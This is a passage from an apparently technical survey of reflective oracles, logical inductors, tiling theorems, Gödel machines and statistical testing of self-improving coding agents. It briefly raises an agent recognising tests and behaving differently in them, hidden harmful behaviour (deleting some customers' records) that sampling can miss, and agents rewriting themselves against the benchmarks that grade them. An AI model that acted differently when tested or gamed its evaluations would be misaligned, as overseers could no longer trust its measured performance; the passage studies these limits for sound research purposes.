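A short list of questions is easier to answer. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn a finite list into a game whose Nash equilibria give the answers. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the list has 200 questions and each program consults the oracle at most three times, the game has 200 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 1,400 players with two choices each. The method requires that the programs always halt and ask only questions on the list. A contrary program that tried to solve the game itself would have to work out its own output first, so it would never halt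 and couldn't be on the list.

A predictor can sometimes calculate consistent forecasts for a small group of known programs, though solving such a large game could take impractically long. For programs in general, operators have no method they could run and rely on. Logical inductors, by contrast, are ordinary algorithms, but their forecasts become consistent only over time.

### An agent that predicts its own policy

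A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and observations. An agent with a reflective oracle can use the oracle to learn its own policy while acting.

AIXI is a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. It treats its own program as outside the environment. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, that replaces planning with self-prediction. For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would receive if it took that action and then behaved as it expects to. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

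Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour using a weighted average over a collection of policies, and it updates the weights as it observes what it does. This learning is guaranteed to work if the collection contains its real policy. But the real policy depends on the average over the whole collection, so it is likely to be more complicated than any policy in the collection. For instance, if the collection contains only policies that ordinary programs can compute, the average may not be computable. Catt and colleagues assumed that a suitable collection existed but didn't construct one.

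Wyeth and colleagues construct a collection of all the policies that programs can compute with access to a single reflective oracle. They show that the collection contains an average of its own members, and also a Self-AIXI policy that uses this average to predict itself. For every policy in the collection, there is a positive number c such that the average gives any sequence of actions at least c times the probability that the policy gives it. If c is one in a million for the agent's real policy, the agent starts out considering that policy very unlikely, but enough observations of its own actions will overcome this.

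The same construction lets several agents learn to predict each other, but only if they all use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say this requirement is hard to justify for separate agents. It is more reasonable for one agent's beliefs about itself and its environment, and they expect the agent to learn successfully even if the real environment doesn't use an oracle.

### Reflective universal inductors

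Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the agent a single model of itself and its surroundings. Each hypothesis is a program that generates the whole history, including the agent's own actions. The agent predicts with a weighted average of all these programs, in which simpler programs can have more weight. The programs can query an oracle about that same average, for example to find out whether it gives the next symbol a probability greater than p of being 1, given the history so far. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an average, called a reflective universal inductor, exists for any suitable choice of starting weights, but they don't know whether it is unique.

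A reflective oracle assigns arbitrary probabilities to the missing outputs of programs that run forever, and these probabilities affect any average that includes them. In a reflective universal inductor, the missing outputs contribute nothing, so the average depends more directly on the starting weights. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge, however, that both kinds of average converge to correct predictions when the real environment is computable.

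The inductor also has disadvantages compared with a reflective oracle. All agents that use the same oracle must start with the same weights, whereas a reflective oracle can serve agents with different weights. Before outputting each symbol, a program must also set a limit on how many questions it will ask. An agent can therefore only approximate the value of its actions over a finite number of steps, while an agent with a reflective oracle can plan over an unlimited future.

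An ordinary program can't replace this oracle either. If one could, another program could use it to estimate each next symbol and always output the one that looked less likely. The inductor would never learn to predict that program, even though it is guaranteed to learn any program it averages over. The new design is closer to how people use trained models, since a single predictor answers all the questions, but it doesn't provide an algorithm for building that predictor.

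### Correct forecasts with bad results

A forecast can be correct and still make the result worse. If the coding agent's success rate is 0.9 − 0.5p after it hears a forecast of p, correctly announcing 60% leads to a 60% success rate, while falsely announcing 0% would lead to 90%. As with the contrary agent, a customer who cares mainly about the payroll would prefer the false forecast as long as the agent believed it.

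There may also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose another agent is easily discouraged, and succeeds 90% of the time if the predictor announces a chance of at least 50%, but only 10% of the time otherwise. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would both be correct, and the predictor's choice between them determines how likely the agent is to succeed. Palacio-Vera finds the same pattern in groups of people who act as they expect others to act, as in a bank run. If they fully believe public predictions, a prediction can come true simply because somebody announced it.

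Reflective oracles have this problem when agents depend on each other. Fallenstein and colleagues describe agents that ask the oracle which of two actions has the higher expected reward. If the rewards are u₁ and u₀, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. For example, if accepting a job is worth 0.8 and declining it 0.5, the probability is 0.65, so the agent accepts. When several such agents interact, they always play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

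For example, suppose two coding agents must save the payroll in the same format. Each gets 1 if both choose the new format, 0.5 if both choose the old one, and 0 if their choices differ. Under some reflective oracles, both choose the old format. Each correctly predicts the other's choice, and neither can gain by switching alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, so these agents defect under every reflective oracle. Critch's proof-searching programs, however, cooperate. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* can treat their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, which gives them a reason to cooperate with an exact copy.

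A single agent's predictions can also hold it back. Suppose Self-AIXI loses 1 point for starting a repair and gains 10 for finishing it, but gives itself only a 5% chance of finishing once it has started. Starting has an expected value of 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so it declines. If it had started, it would have found that finishing was its best action. Because it never starts, it may never discover this, and its forecast that it will decline keeps coming true.

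Meulemans and colleagues prove that failures of this general kind can be permanent. They consider agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that. For any such number, there is a computable environment and a measure of simplicity for which the agent never approaches its best policy, even though its hypotheses include the truth. The measure of simplicity is chosen to cause the failure, so the theorem doesn't show that failures are common. They also prove that agents that plan further and further ahead, with smaller and smaller errors, do approach the best response to their own beliefs.

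## Probabilistic trust in one's own later judgement

The coding agent cannot in general prove that its successor's proofs are right, but it might accept that they are probably right. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that reasons probabilistically can have well-founded confidence in its later beliefs, though this confidence is never complete and is hard to apply to a single repair job.

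### Löb's argument with probabilities

Löb's proof used a statement L equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". If we replace "T proves L" with "the agent's probability for L is at least 95%" and let P be the false statement 0 = 1, L becomes equivalent to "the agent's probability for L is below 95%".

Löb's proof used internal necessitation, by which a theory that proves L also proves that it proves L. In the matching step here, an agent that gives L a probability of at least 95% is certain that it does. An agent that always knew its own probabilities exactly could not give L any consistent probability. If it gave L 95% or more, it would be certain that L was false, and so would give it 0%. If it gave L less than 95%, it would be certain that L was true, and so would give it 100%.

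But suppose the agent knows its probabilities only approximately. It can then give L a probability of 95% and be unsure whether that is slightly above or below the threshold. Internal necessitation fails in that case, so the rest of Löb's argument doesn't follow.

### The reflection principle

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász turned this idea into a theorem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the work in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) and described it as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem. Tarski showed that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own statements, because if it could, it could also state the liar paradox.

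Write P(A) for the agent's probability for a statement A. The reflection principle requires that, for every A and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

For example, if the agent gives a repair a 70% chance of being safe, it is certain that its probability lies between 69% and 71%, and between 69.999% and 70.001%, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 70%. The principle also implies that if the agent gives any chance to the claim "my probability that the repair is safe is from 69% to 71% inclusive", then that claim is true. So the agent can't satisfy the principle by believing every claim about its own probabilities.

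Let A be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half". If P(A) were 0.4, the agent would be certain that P(A) was between 0.3 and 0.45. It would therefore be certain of A, and P(A) would be 1, not 0.4. If P(A) were 0.6, the agent would be certain that A was false, and P(A) would be 0, not 0.6. The only consistent value is 0.5. The agent then knows its probability to within any margin, but not whether it is below one half.

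The probabilities must also be coherent. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that coherent probabilities come from a weighting of the theory's models, which are the complete ways of making its axioms true. P(A) is the total weight of the models in which A holds. Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable probabilities exist, but, as with reflective oracles, no program can compute them. Later, *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) studied axioms for probabilities that can refer to themselves, using an analogy between having probability 1 and being true.

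### A market in mathematical statements

Coherence is an unrealistic requirement for an agent that has to calculate, because a coherent agent is already certain of everything that follows from its axioms, including the 87,653rd digit of π and the output of every program that halts. The coding agent, for example, may know a patch's full text without yet knowing whether the patch passes the tests.

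*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for this kind of uncertainty. It treats the agent's probabilities as market prices. On day n, a share in the statement φ costs Pₙ(φ) dollars and is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares each day in response to the prices. It is efficient if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must change continuously with the prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at a particular price.

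A trader's holdings have one value for each assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with what the prover has proved so far. The trader exploits the market if the highest of these values grows without limit over time while the lowest never falls below some fixed bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the agent prices "patch n passes the tests" at 60 cents every day, for a series of patches that all pass. A trader can buy one share, wait for the prover to confirm the result, collect 40 cents of profit and buy again. Its profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep the price at 60 cents. In general, if an efficient program can list theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, even if the prover needs far longer than n days to reach φₙ.

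The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one. It gives each a limited budget and scales down the trades of those further along the list, so that their total possible losses are finite. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. On day n, the algorithm chooses prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. These gains total at most $1, so the combined trader can't exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader can.

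To find such prices, suppose we raise the price of every share the combined trader would buy and lower the price of every share it would sell. Because its orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices.

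### Knowing one's own probabilities

A logical inductor can price statements about its own prices. Take a list of statements φₙ with bounds aₙ and bₙ, all of which an efficient program can write out, and any such list of positive margins δₙ that shrink to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, for which

- if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
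- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

The inductor learns whether its probability lies in a given range, except when the probability is very close to an end of the range. This is weaker than the reflection principle, because the inductor becomes only nearly certain, and only after enough days, but a program can achieve it.

The sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half" has a version for each day. Let χₙ be a statement for which the theory proves

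χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < 1/2.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 1/2. Traders could profit by buying if the price were clearly below 50 cents, because χₙ would then be true, or by selling if it were clearly above, because χₙ would then be false. The price therefore settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on.

The contrary agent produces a sentence of this kind. Suppose on job n it runs the inductor, idles if the forecast of success is at least 50%, and otherwise completes the repair. If the theory can prove that the agent does this, "repair n passes" is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, and the forecasts approach 50%. Traders can't exploit these forecasts, but the forecasts don't help the customer choose. Anyone who calculated the price on day n to enough decimal places would know whether that repair passes.

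### Trusting one's later probabilities

Let f(n) be some day later than n. (The theorems also require that a program can calculate f(n) in a time no greater than a fixed power of f(n).) Write Eₙ for the inductor's expected value on day n, and ≈ for a difference that shrinks to 0. For any list of statements that an efficient program can write out,

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)).

So if the agent expects its probability next week to average 80%, its probability today is already about 80%.

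An agent's current probability for a statement can equal the probability it expects to assign later, even if it doesn't trust its later judgement. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that assigns φ a probability of 50% today. It expects to learn later whether φ is true, and then to assign φ a probability of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected later probability is therefore also 50%, but it has good reason to ignore what it will believe later.

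Trust requires something like

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where the vertical bar means "given that" and ≳ allows a shortfall that shrinks to 0. If the agent learned that it would later be more than 95% confident that a change was safe, it would be at least 95% confident now. Suppose it sees a 40% chance of becoming that confident. It must then give at least 0.95 × 40% = 38% to the claim that it will become that confident and the change will be safe.

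When stated this exactly, the condition is false for some statements. Let φ be "my later probability for this statement will be below 95%". If the agent learns that its later probability will be above 95%, it can conclude that φ is false. It is right to disagree with its later self, because it knows the exact probability and its later self doesn't.

The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "is above p" with a gradual one. Let Ind_δ(x > p) be 0 when x is at most p, rise in a straight line as x goes from p to p + δ, and stay at 1 from there. Let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Then for every list of probabilities pₙ and positive margins δₙ that an efficient program can write out,

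Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Ind_δₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Ind_δₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)).

If φₙ is always 0 = 1, the left side is close to 0, so the expectation on the right must be too. The inductor therefore becomes nearly certain that it won't later be confident that 0 = 1. A theory that proved □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 would be inconsistent, but the inductor gives the corresponding claim about itself only a probability close to 1.

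### What the coding agent may believe about its successor

Suppose the coding agent is a logical inductor, and the upgrade gives it more computing time but leaves its algorithm unchanged. The successor is then the same inductor on a later day, so the self-trust theorem applies. The agent can defer to the successor on whether a change is safe without predicting which changes the successor will approve, as the Vingean principle requires.

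The agent may also trust a successor that uses a stronger theory. Let T′ be any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, and let g be any computable function, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to T′ having no proof of a contradiction in g(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1. So if ZFC is consistent, an agent that reasons in PA can become confident in ZFC's practical consistency. Proofs of such claims in PA may be impractically long, but the inductor doesn't need them. It also comes to assign low probability to the consistency of inconsistent theories, often well before anyone could find the contradiction.

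This confidence covers many of the successor's conclusions about payrolls. Suppose the successor proves that a change loses no records on a particular date. If this were false, a finite calculation would refute it, and the proof and calculation together would form a contradiction in T′. So if the agent is confident that T′ has no contradiction of that length, it can be confident in the conclusion. Consistency isn't enough for claims about every possible date. The inductor also never becomes certain that T′ is consistent for proofs of every length, unless its own theory proves this.

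If the upgrade replaces the agent's way of reasoning, the self-trust theorem no longer applies, because the successor's probabilities aren't the inductor's own. The agent can still learn from the successor's record. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start believing the rest. If an efficient program can list the new system's claims and all of them are theorems, then after enough days the agent will believe each new claim by the day it appears on the list. But this trust develops only after the system has been working for some time, and the operator has to decide whether to install the upgrade before it has a record.

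The customer can learn little about the payroll job from any of this, because the theorems describe what happens eventually over an endless list of statements. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary ones, the result would still be a logical inductor. An agent could therefore satisfy every theorem in this section and still be certain of something false on the day of the job.

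Nor can anyone calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any statement φ and margin ε and give a day after which the inductor's probability for φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were a theorem. To find out whether φ is a theorem, one could then run two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Look for a margin and a later day than the program gives for that margin, on which the probability for φ is still too low.

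If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof will find one. If it isn't, its probability approaches some number below 1, so the search through margins and days will succeed. A computable waiting time would therefore let a program decide which statements are theorems, which no program can do. So the waiting time must be uncomputable for every logical inductor, including any faster one that somebody might invent.

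The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. For each set of prices it considers, it checks every assignment of true and false to the statements in the day's trades, and each added statement can double the number of assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also point out that it doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next. An agent's belief that its later judgements will be sound gives it no reason to expect to find a repair within eight hours.

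### Tiling without proofs

An agent may want to modify its successor even if it trusts what the successor will believe. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) asks when an agent that maximises expected utility would leave its successor unmodified. It defines one agent as trusting another if, given the chance to modify the other, the first doesn't prefer to do so. An agent's design tiles if, at each moment, the agent trusts its later selves in this sense.

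Many designs fail this test because their preferences change as they learn more. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth an average of ($100 − $10)/2 = $45. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. Its earlier self would therefore want to rewrite it so that it pays.

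Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this conflict. The agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. In UDT 1.0, it chooses each response when it needs it, using its original beliefs:

π*(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π*(o) = a),

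where π* is the agent's policy, o is what it observes and u is its utility.

Demski and colleagues prove a tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 from a single assumption, **policy fairness**, which means that a policy's utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving, not on whether it rewrote itself to behave that way. For any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. Under policy fairness the two have equal utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

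They find this result unsatisfying. The agent makes every decision in advance, so there is no later decision for it to trust. The coding agent can't decide everything in advance, since it would have to work out its successor's response to every payroll file before installing the upgrade.

UDT 1.0 makes each decision when it comes up, but it can fail to coordinate those decisions. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4 and pressing green only 0.2 × 10 = $2. It may therefore press red both times, though it would do better to modify itself to press green.

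**Policy coordination** rules this out. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy looks at least as good to the agent as the action it would actually take. UDT 1.0 tiles if both policy coordination and policy fairness hold. But policy coordination comes close to assuming the conclusion, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. They call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

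### Faith in joint argmax

The last theorem requires the agent to reason about how its successor decides. "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. **Faith in joint argmax** concerns the best combination of the agent's current action and the successor's later one. The agent may not know which later action belongs to that combination, but it must expect at least as much utility from "the successor will take whichever action belongs to the best combination" as from the best combination itself.

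Suppose the coding agent is considering a modification that would force its successor to use patch A. The proof goes as follows:

1. Forcing patch A is worth the same as not forcing it when the successor is going to use patch A anyway. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an action by the agent, without self-modification, and a patch chosen by the successor.
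3. By faith in joint argmax, the best combination is worth no more than acting well now and leaving the successor to use the patch that belongs to it.
4. The patch that belongs to the best combination is the one that the successor's own decision rule selects. This is another coordination assumption.
5. The agent knows that its successor follows this rule, so it can simply expect the successor to choose as it normally would.

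Forcing patch A is therefore worth no more than letting the successor choose. The agent doesn't need to know which patch the successor will choose, so the result satisfies the Vingean principle in form.

Most of the trust comes from steps 3 and 4, and both rest on assumptions. If the best combination is worth 0.9, faith in joint argmax requires the agent to value the successor's unknown choice at 0.9 or more. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The theorem also allows only modifications that set the successor's response to a single observation and don't cause further modifications. Retraining a coding agent would change its responses to almost every observation, so the theorem wouldn't cover it.

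The theorem does prove that these assumptions are enough, and it shows what a better theory would have to explain. Demski and colleagues hope to replace the assumptions with results about a modified logical inductor. One difficulty is that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, while UDT relies on the agent's original beliefs. Another is that a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements on any day, and a statement describing all those probabilities is longer than any statement on that list. UDT would need probabilities for such descriptions to plan for everything the agent might later believe. Demski and colleagues have conjectures about how to solve these problems but no tiling theorem yet.

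### Allowing a margin of error

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption by letting the agent undervalue the successor's choice by up to ε. This error enters the proof only at step 3, and no later step enlarges it. If the agent values the best combination at 0.9 and the successor's unknown choice at 0.87, forcing a patch can look at most 0.03 better than leaving the successor alone. Errors about coordination and the successor's decision rule add to this bound in the same way.

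The paper then considers an agent that learns over many rounds, and argues that under further conditions the average error shrinks to 0. The error in any particular round could still be large. An agent that made an error of 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and none in between, would have an average error of 0.004 after 1,000 rounds, but the operator might install the upgrade in round 1,000, when the error is 1.

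One further condition is that the agent's choice in one situation gives it no evidence about its choice in another. Without this condition, the agent can choose the worse option, as in this example adapted from the paper. Suppose a careful patch is worth 0.9 if the successor tests it thoroughly and 0.2 if it doesn't, while a quick patch is worth 0.8 and 0.1 respectively. The careful patch is better in both cases. But if the agent takes choosing the careful patch as a sign that its successor won't test, and choosing the quick patch as a sign that it will, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and chooses the quick patch.

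The paper offers two ways to drop this condition. The first is to assume that the agent's actual choice in one situation is the best match for every choice it could make in the other, but then the resulting policy isn't guaranteed to be the best overall. The second is to require the agent to explore, so that it learns the values by trying the alternatives. Exploring could be expensive when the agent is handling a customer's payroll, and some alternatives can't be undone. Demski and colleagues note that an agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself is good, because it never sees all the consequences.

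Even without any error margin, the tiling theorems compare options by the agent's own estimates. Suppose the coding agent believes that its successor will complete 90% of repair jobs and that no modification would improve on this, but the real success rate is 50%. The agent can satisfy all the theorems' assumptions and leave the successor unmodified, and half the repairs will still fail.

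## Estimating capability from test results

An agent that expects to complete 90% of repair jobs but actually completes 50% can discover its mistake by doing some jobs. If its success rate were 90%, it would complete 10 or fewer jobs in only about one of every 140,000 sets of 20. Testing the agent this way doesn't require proving anything about its code or predicting its individual steps. The test gives an estimate of the agent's success rate on a stated distribution of jobs, with a known chance of being wrong.

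### How many tests an estimate needs

Suppose the operator draws n jobs at random from those that customers submit, and the agent gets eight hours for each. Let r be the agent's true success rate on such jobs and r̂ the proportion of the n jobs it completes. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that for any margin t,

P(|r̂ − r| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

If the operator wants a margin of 5 percentage points and accepts a 5% chance that the estimate is off by more than that, n must be at least ln(40)/0.005, or 738 tests. If the agent completes 590 of them, about 80%, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is between 75% and 85%. With only 200 tests, the margin is about 10 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests, and a margin of 1 point takes more than 18,000.

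These numbers don't depend on how many different jobs customers might submit, so sampling works even if the possible jobs are unlimited. It also works for the agent that hands in a blank file on any job long enough for a program p to halt first. No general method can tell whether such agents succeed at every job, but 738 random jobs will show how often one succeeds at the jobs customers actually submit. If p halts only after a billion steps, the sample will probably contain no job long enough to trigger a blank file, but few customers would be affected.

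Showing that a disastrous failure is rare takes many more tests. If the agent destroys a customer's records in a fraction f of jobs, the chance of no such failure in n tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%, so 300 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If each test takes eight hours, running them one after another would take 27 years. Running many copies of the agent at once would take less time but the same amount of computation. A single failure in the 30,000 tests would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 10,000.

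All these figures assume that the test jobs come from the same distribution as the future ones, that the agent doesn't change, and that it doesn't recognise tests and behave differently in them. If the agent learns during the tests, the operator has to reset it after each job so that every job tests the same agent.

### What a sample can miss

Suppose the agent completes every ordinary job but deletes the records of any company that pays its staff in two currencies. If such companies make up 1% of customers, the chance that 200 random tests include none of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If they make up 1 in 10,000, the chance rises to about 98%. If the operator draws test jobs only from companies that use one currency, no number of tests will reveal the problem.

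Majumdar uses mixtures of this kind to argue that claims about general intelligence depend on the distribution of tasks. Suppose his breadth axiom lets an agent fail 10% of tasks. In Theorem 6.2, he takes any task that the agent fails and makes it 11% of the mixture. The agent then fails more than 10% of the time, so it no longer satisfies the axiom.

That part is correct, but Majumdar also concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can have this effect. This doesn't follow, because the change has to be large enough to push the agent's failure rate above the limit. If the agent fails only 4% of tasks, a change that moves less than 6% of the probability from some tasks to others cannot raise its failure rate above 10%. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already at its limit, as a perfect agent would always be if the axiom allowed no failures.

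The operator can use the same reasoning to judge how far to trust an old estimate. If at most 5% of the probability has moved between tasks since the tests, the success rate has changed by at most 5 points. An agent with an estimated rate of 80%, give or take 5 points, would still succeed at least 70% of the time. If the task distribution can change without limit, the operator can count on no more than the agent's success rate on its worst task. Majumdar proves this for finite lists of tasks in Theorem 6.4.

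According to Theorem 6.6, for any number of tests and any rule for judging from the results whether an agent qualifies, there are two distributions such that the agent qualifies under only one, and the rule is wrong at least half the time for one of them. The proof compares a distribution without the fatal task to one where that task's share is a fixed amount above the tolerance. But if the tolerance is 10% and the share is 11%, the chance that 200 tests all miss the fatal task is less than one in ten billion. A rule that checks whether that task appeared would almost always be right under both distributions, so the proof fails.

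No fixed number of tests can settle, for every distribution of tasks, whether an agent's success rate meets a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and the agent always fails one task and passes all the others. The agent qualifies if that task makes up exactly 10% of the distribution, but not if it makes up 10.001%. The results of 200 tests would look almost the same in both cases, so any rule that is usually right about one will usually be wrong about the other. Running more tests doesn't solve the problem, because the same argument works with a second figure even closer to 10%.

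An operator can handle this by allowing a third verdict. Suppose a customer requires a 90% success rate and the operator runs 738 tests. The operator can accept the agent if it completes at least 95% of them, reject it if it completes less than 85%, and otherwise report that the result is too close to call.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Nobody can test an upgrade before it exists, so a self-improving agent needs some way to decide which changes to make and which to keep. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

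The machine starts with a program that solves problems and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the rewards it can earn, the cost of computation and whatever its designers know about the environment. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular change to the code now would give a higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher.

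If the machine leaves its code as it is, it can keep looking for better rewrites. A proof that rewriting now is better therefore takes those later rewrites into account, and Schmidhuber calls the change "globally optimal" in this sense. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the conclusion holds only if they are also true, and consistent axioms can still describe the customer's payroll incorrectly.

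The machine only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the few resources the change uses. However, the extra speed is valuable only if it leads to good rewrites. To prove that it will, the machine has to reason about whether what it proves later will be true, so the Löbian obstacle can arise even here.

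Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, however much computation it has, and that in some environments it would never find a proof. He gives less weight to Rice's theorem, because a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. He is right about questions with finite budgets, though the proofs may still be too long to find.

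### Replacing proofs with tests

Even a simple change to an agent built on a language model is hard to prove useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. The paper's system builds each new version and then judges it by its results on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

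The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The language model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the code around it. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
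2. Have the parent read the logs of its own benchmark runs, propose a new feature and add it to a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, discard it.

The archive includes agents that score lower than their parents. On one benchmark, the best agent's lineage contained two such drops. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporary loss, but only after proving that it would lead to a net gain. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stay fixed, so the system has the unchanging meta level that some designers prefer.

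Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repair tasks from real software projects. The success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents had learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to make more precise edits, and to try a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt. Two other versions improved less, one with no archive and one in which the original agent made all the changes. A single run took about two weeks.

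Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, who wrote about Kleene's theorem and language models, point out that such systems still depend on outside benchmarks. They cite studies in which language models that revised their own work without outside feedback soon stopped improving and often got worse.

### Choosing the best version on the tests that grade it

If an operator tests many versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is probably higher than the version's true success rate, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. Suppose 80 versions all have a true success rate of 30%, and the operator tests each on 50 jobs, with independent results. The highest score will be about 46% on average.

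The *Darwin Gödel Machine* results on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, fit this pattern. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the success rate rose from 14.0% for the first agent to 38.0% for the best. Zhang, Hu and colleagues then tested both agents on the full benchmark, where the first scored 14.2% and the best 30.7%. The best agent's score fell by about 7 points, while the score of the first agent, which nobody had selected for its performance, barely changed. The paper presents the full-benchmark scores as more accurate but doesn't attribute the drop to selection. Selection would produce a gap like this, but with only 50 tasks, 7 points isn't strong evidence of bias.

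Majumdar's Theorem 6.3 limits the average bias to √(2I/n), where n is the number of test tasks and I measures how much information the chosen agent contains about them. If the 80 upgrades existed before the operator drew the 50 tasks, I is at most ln(80), or about 4.4, and the limit is 42 points. A sharper standard version gives 21 points, closer to the 16 in the example. If the agents rewrite themselves after reading their test results, as in the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, I can be much larger and the limit may be useless.

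The simplest remedy is to grade the winner on tasks that were not used to build or choose it. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a search that takes a smaller step in this direction. It scores agents on 50 SWE-bench tasks, then tests the top two on the whole benchmark. This reduces the influence of luck on the first 50 tasks, but choosing between the two on the larger set could reintroduce a little bias.

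Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested each of their best agents on the benchmark it had not used. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original agent's 14.2%. The agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original. So some of the improvement was general, but its size depended heavily on which tasks guided the search.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

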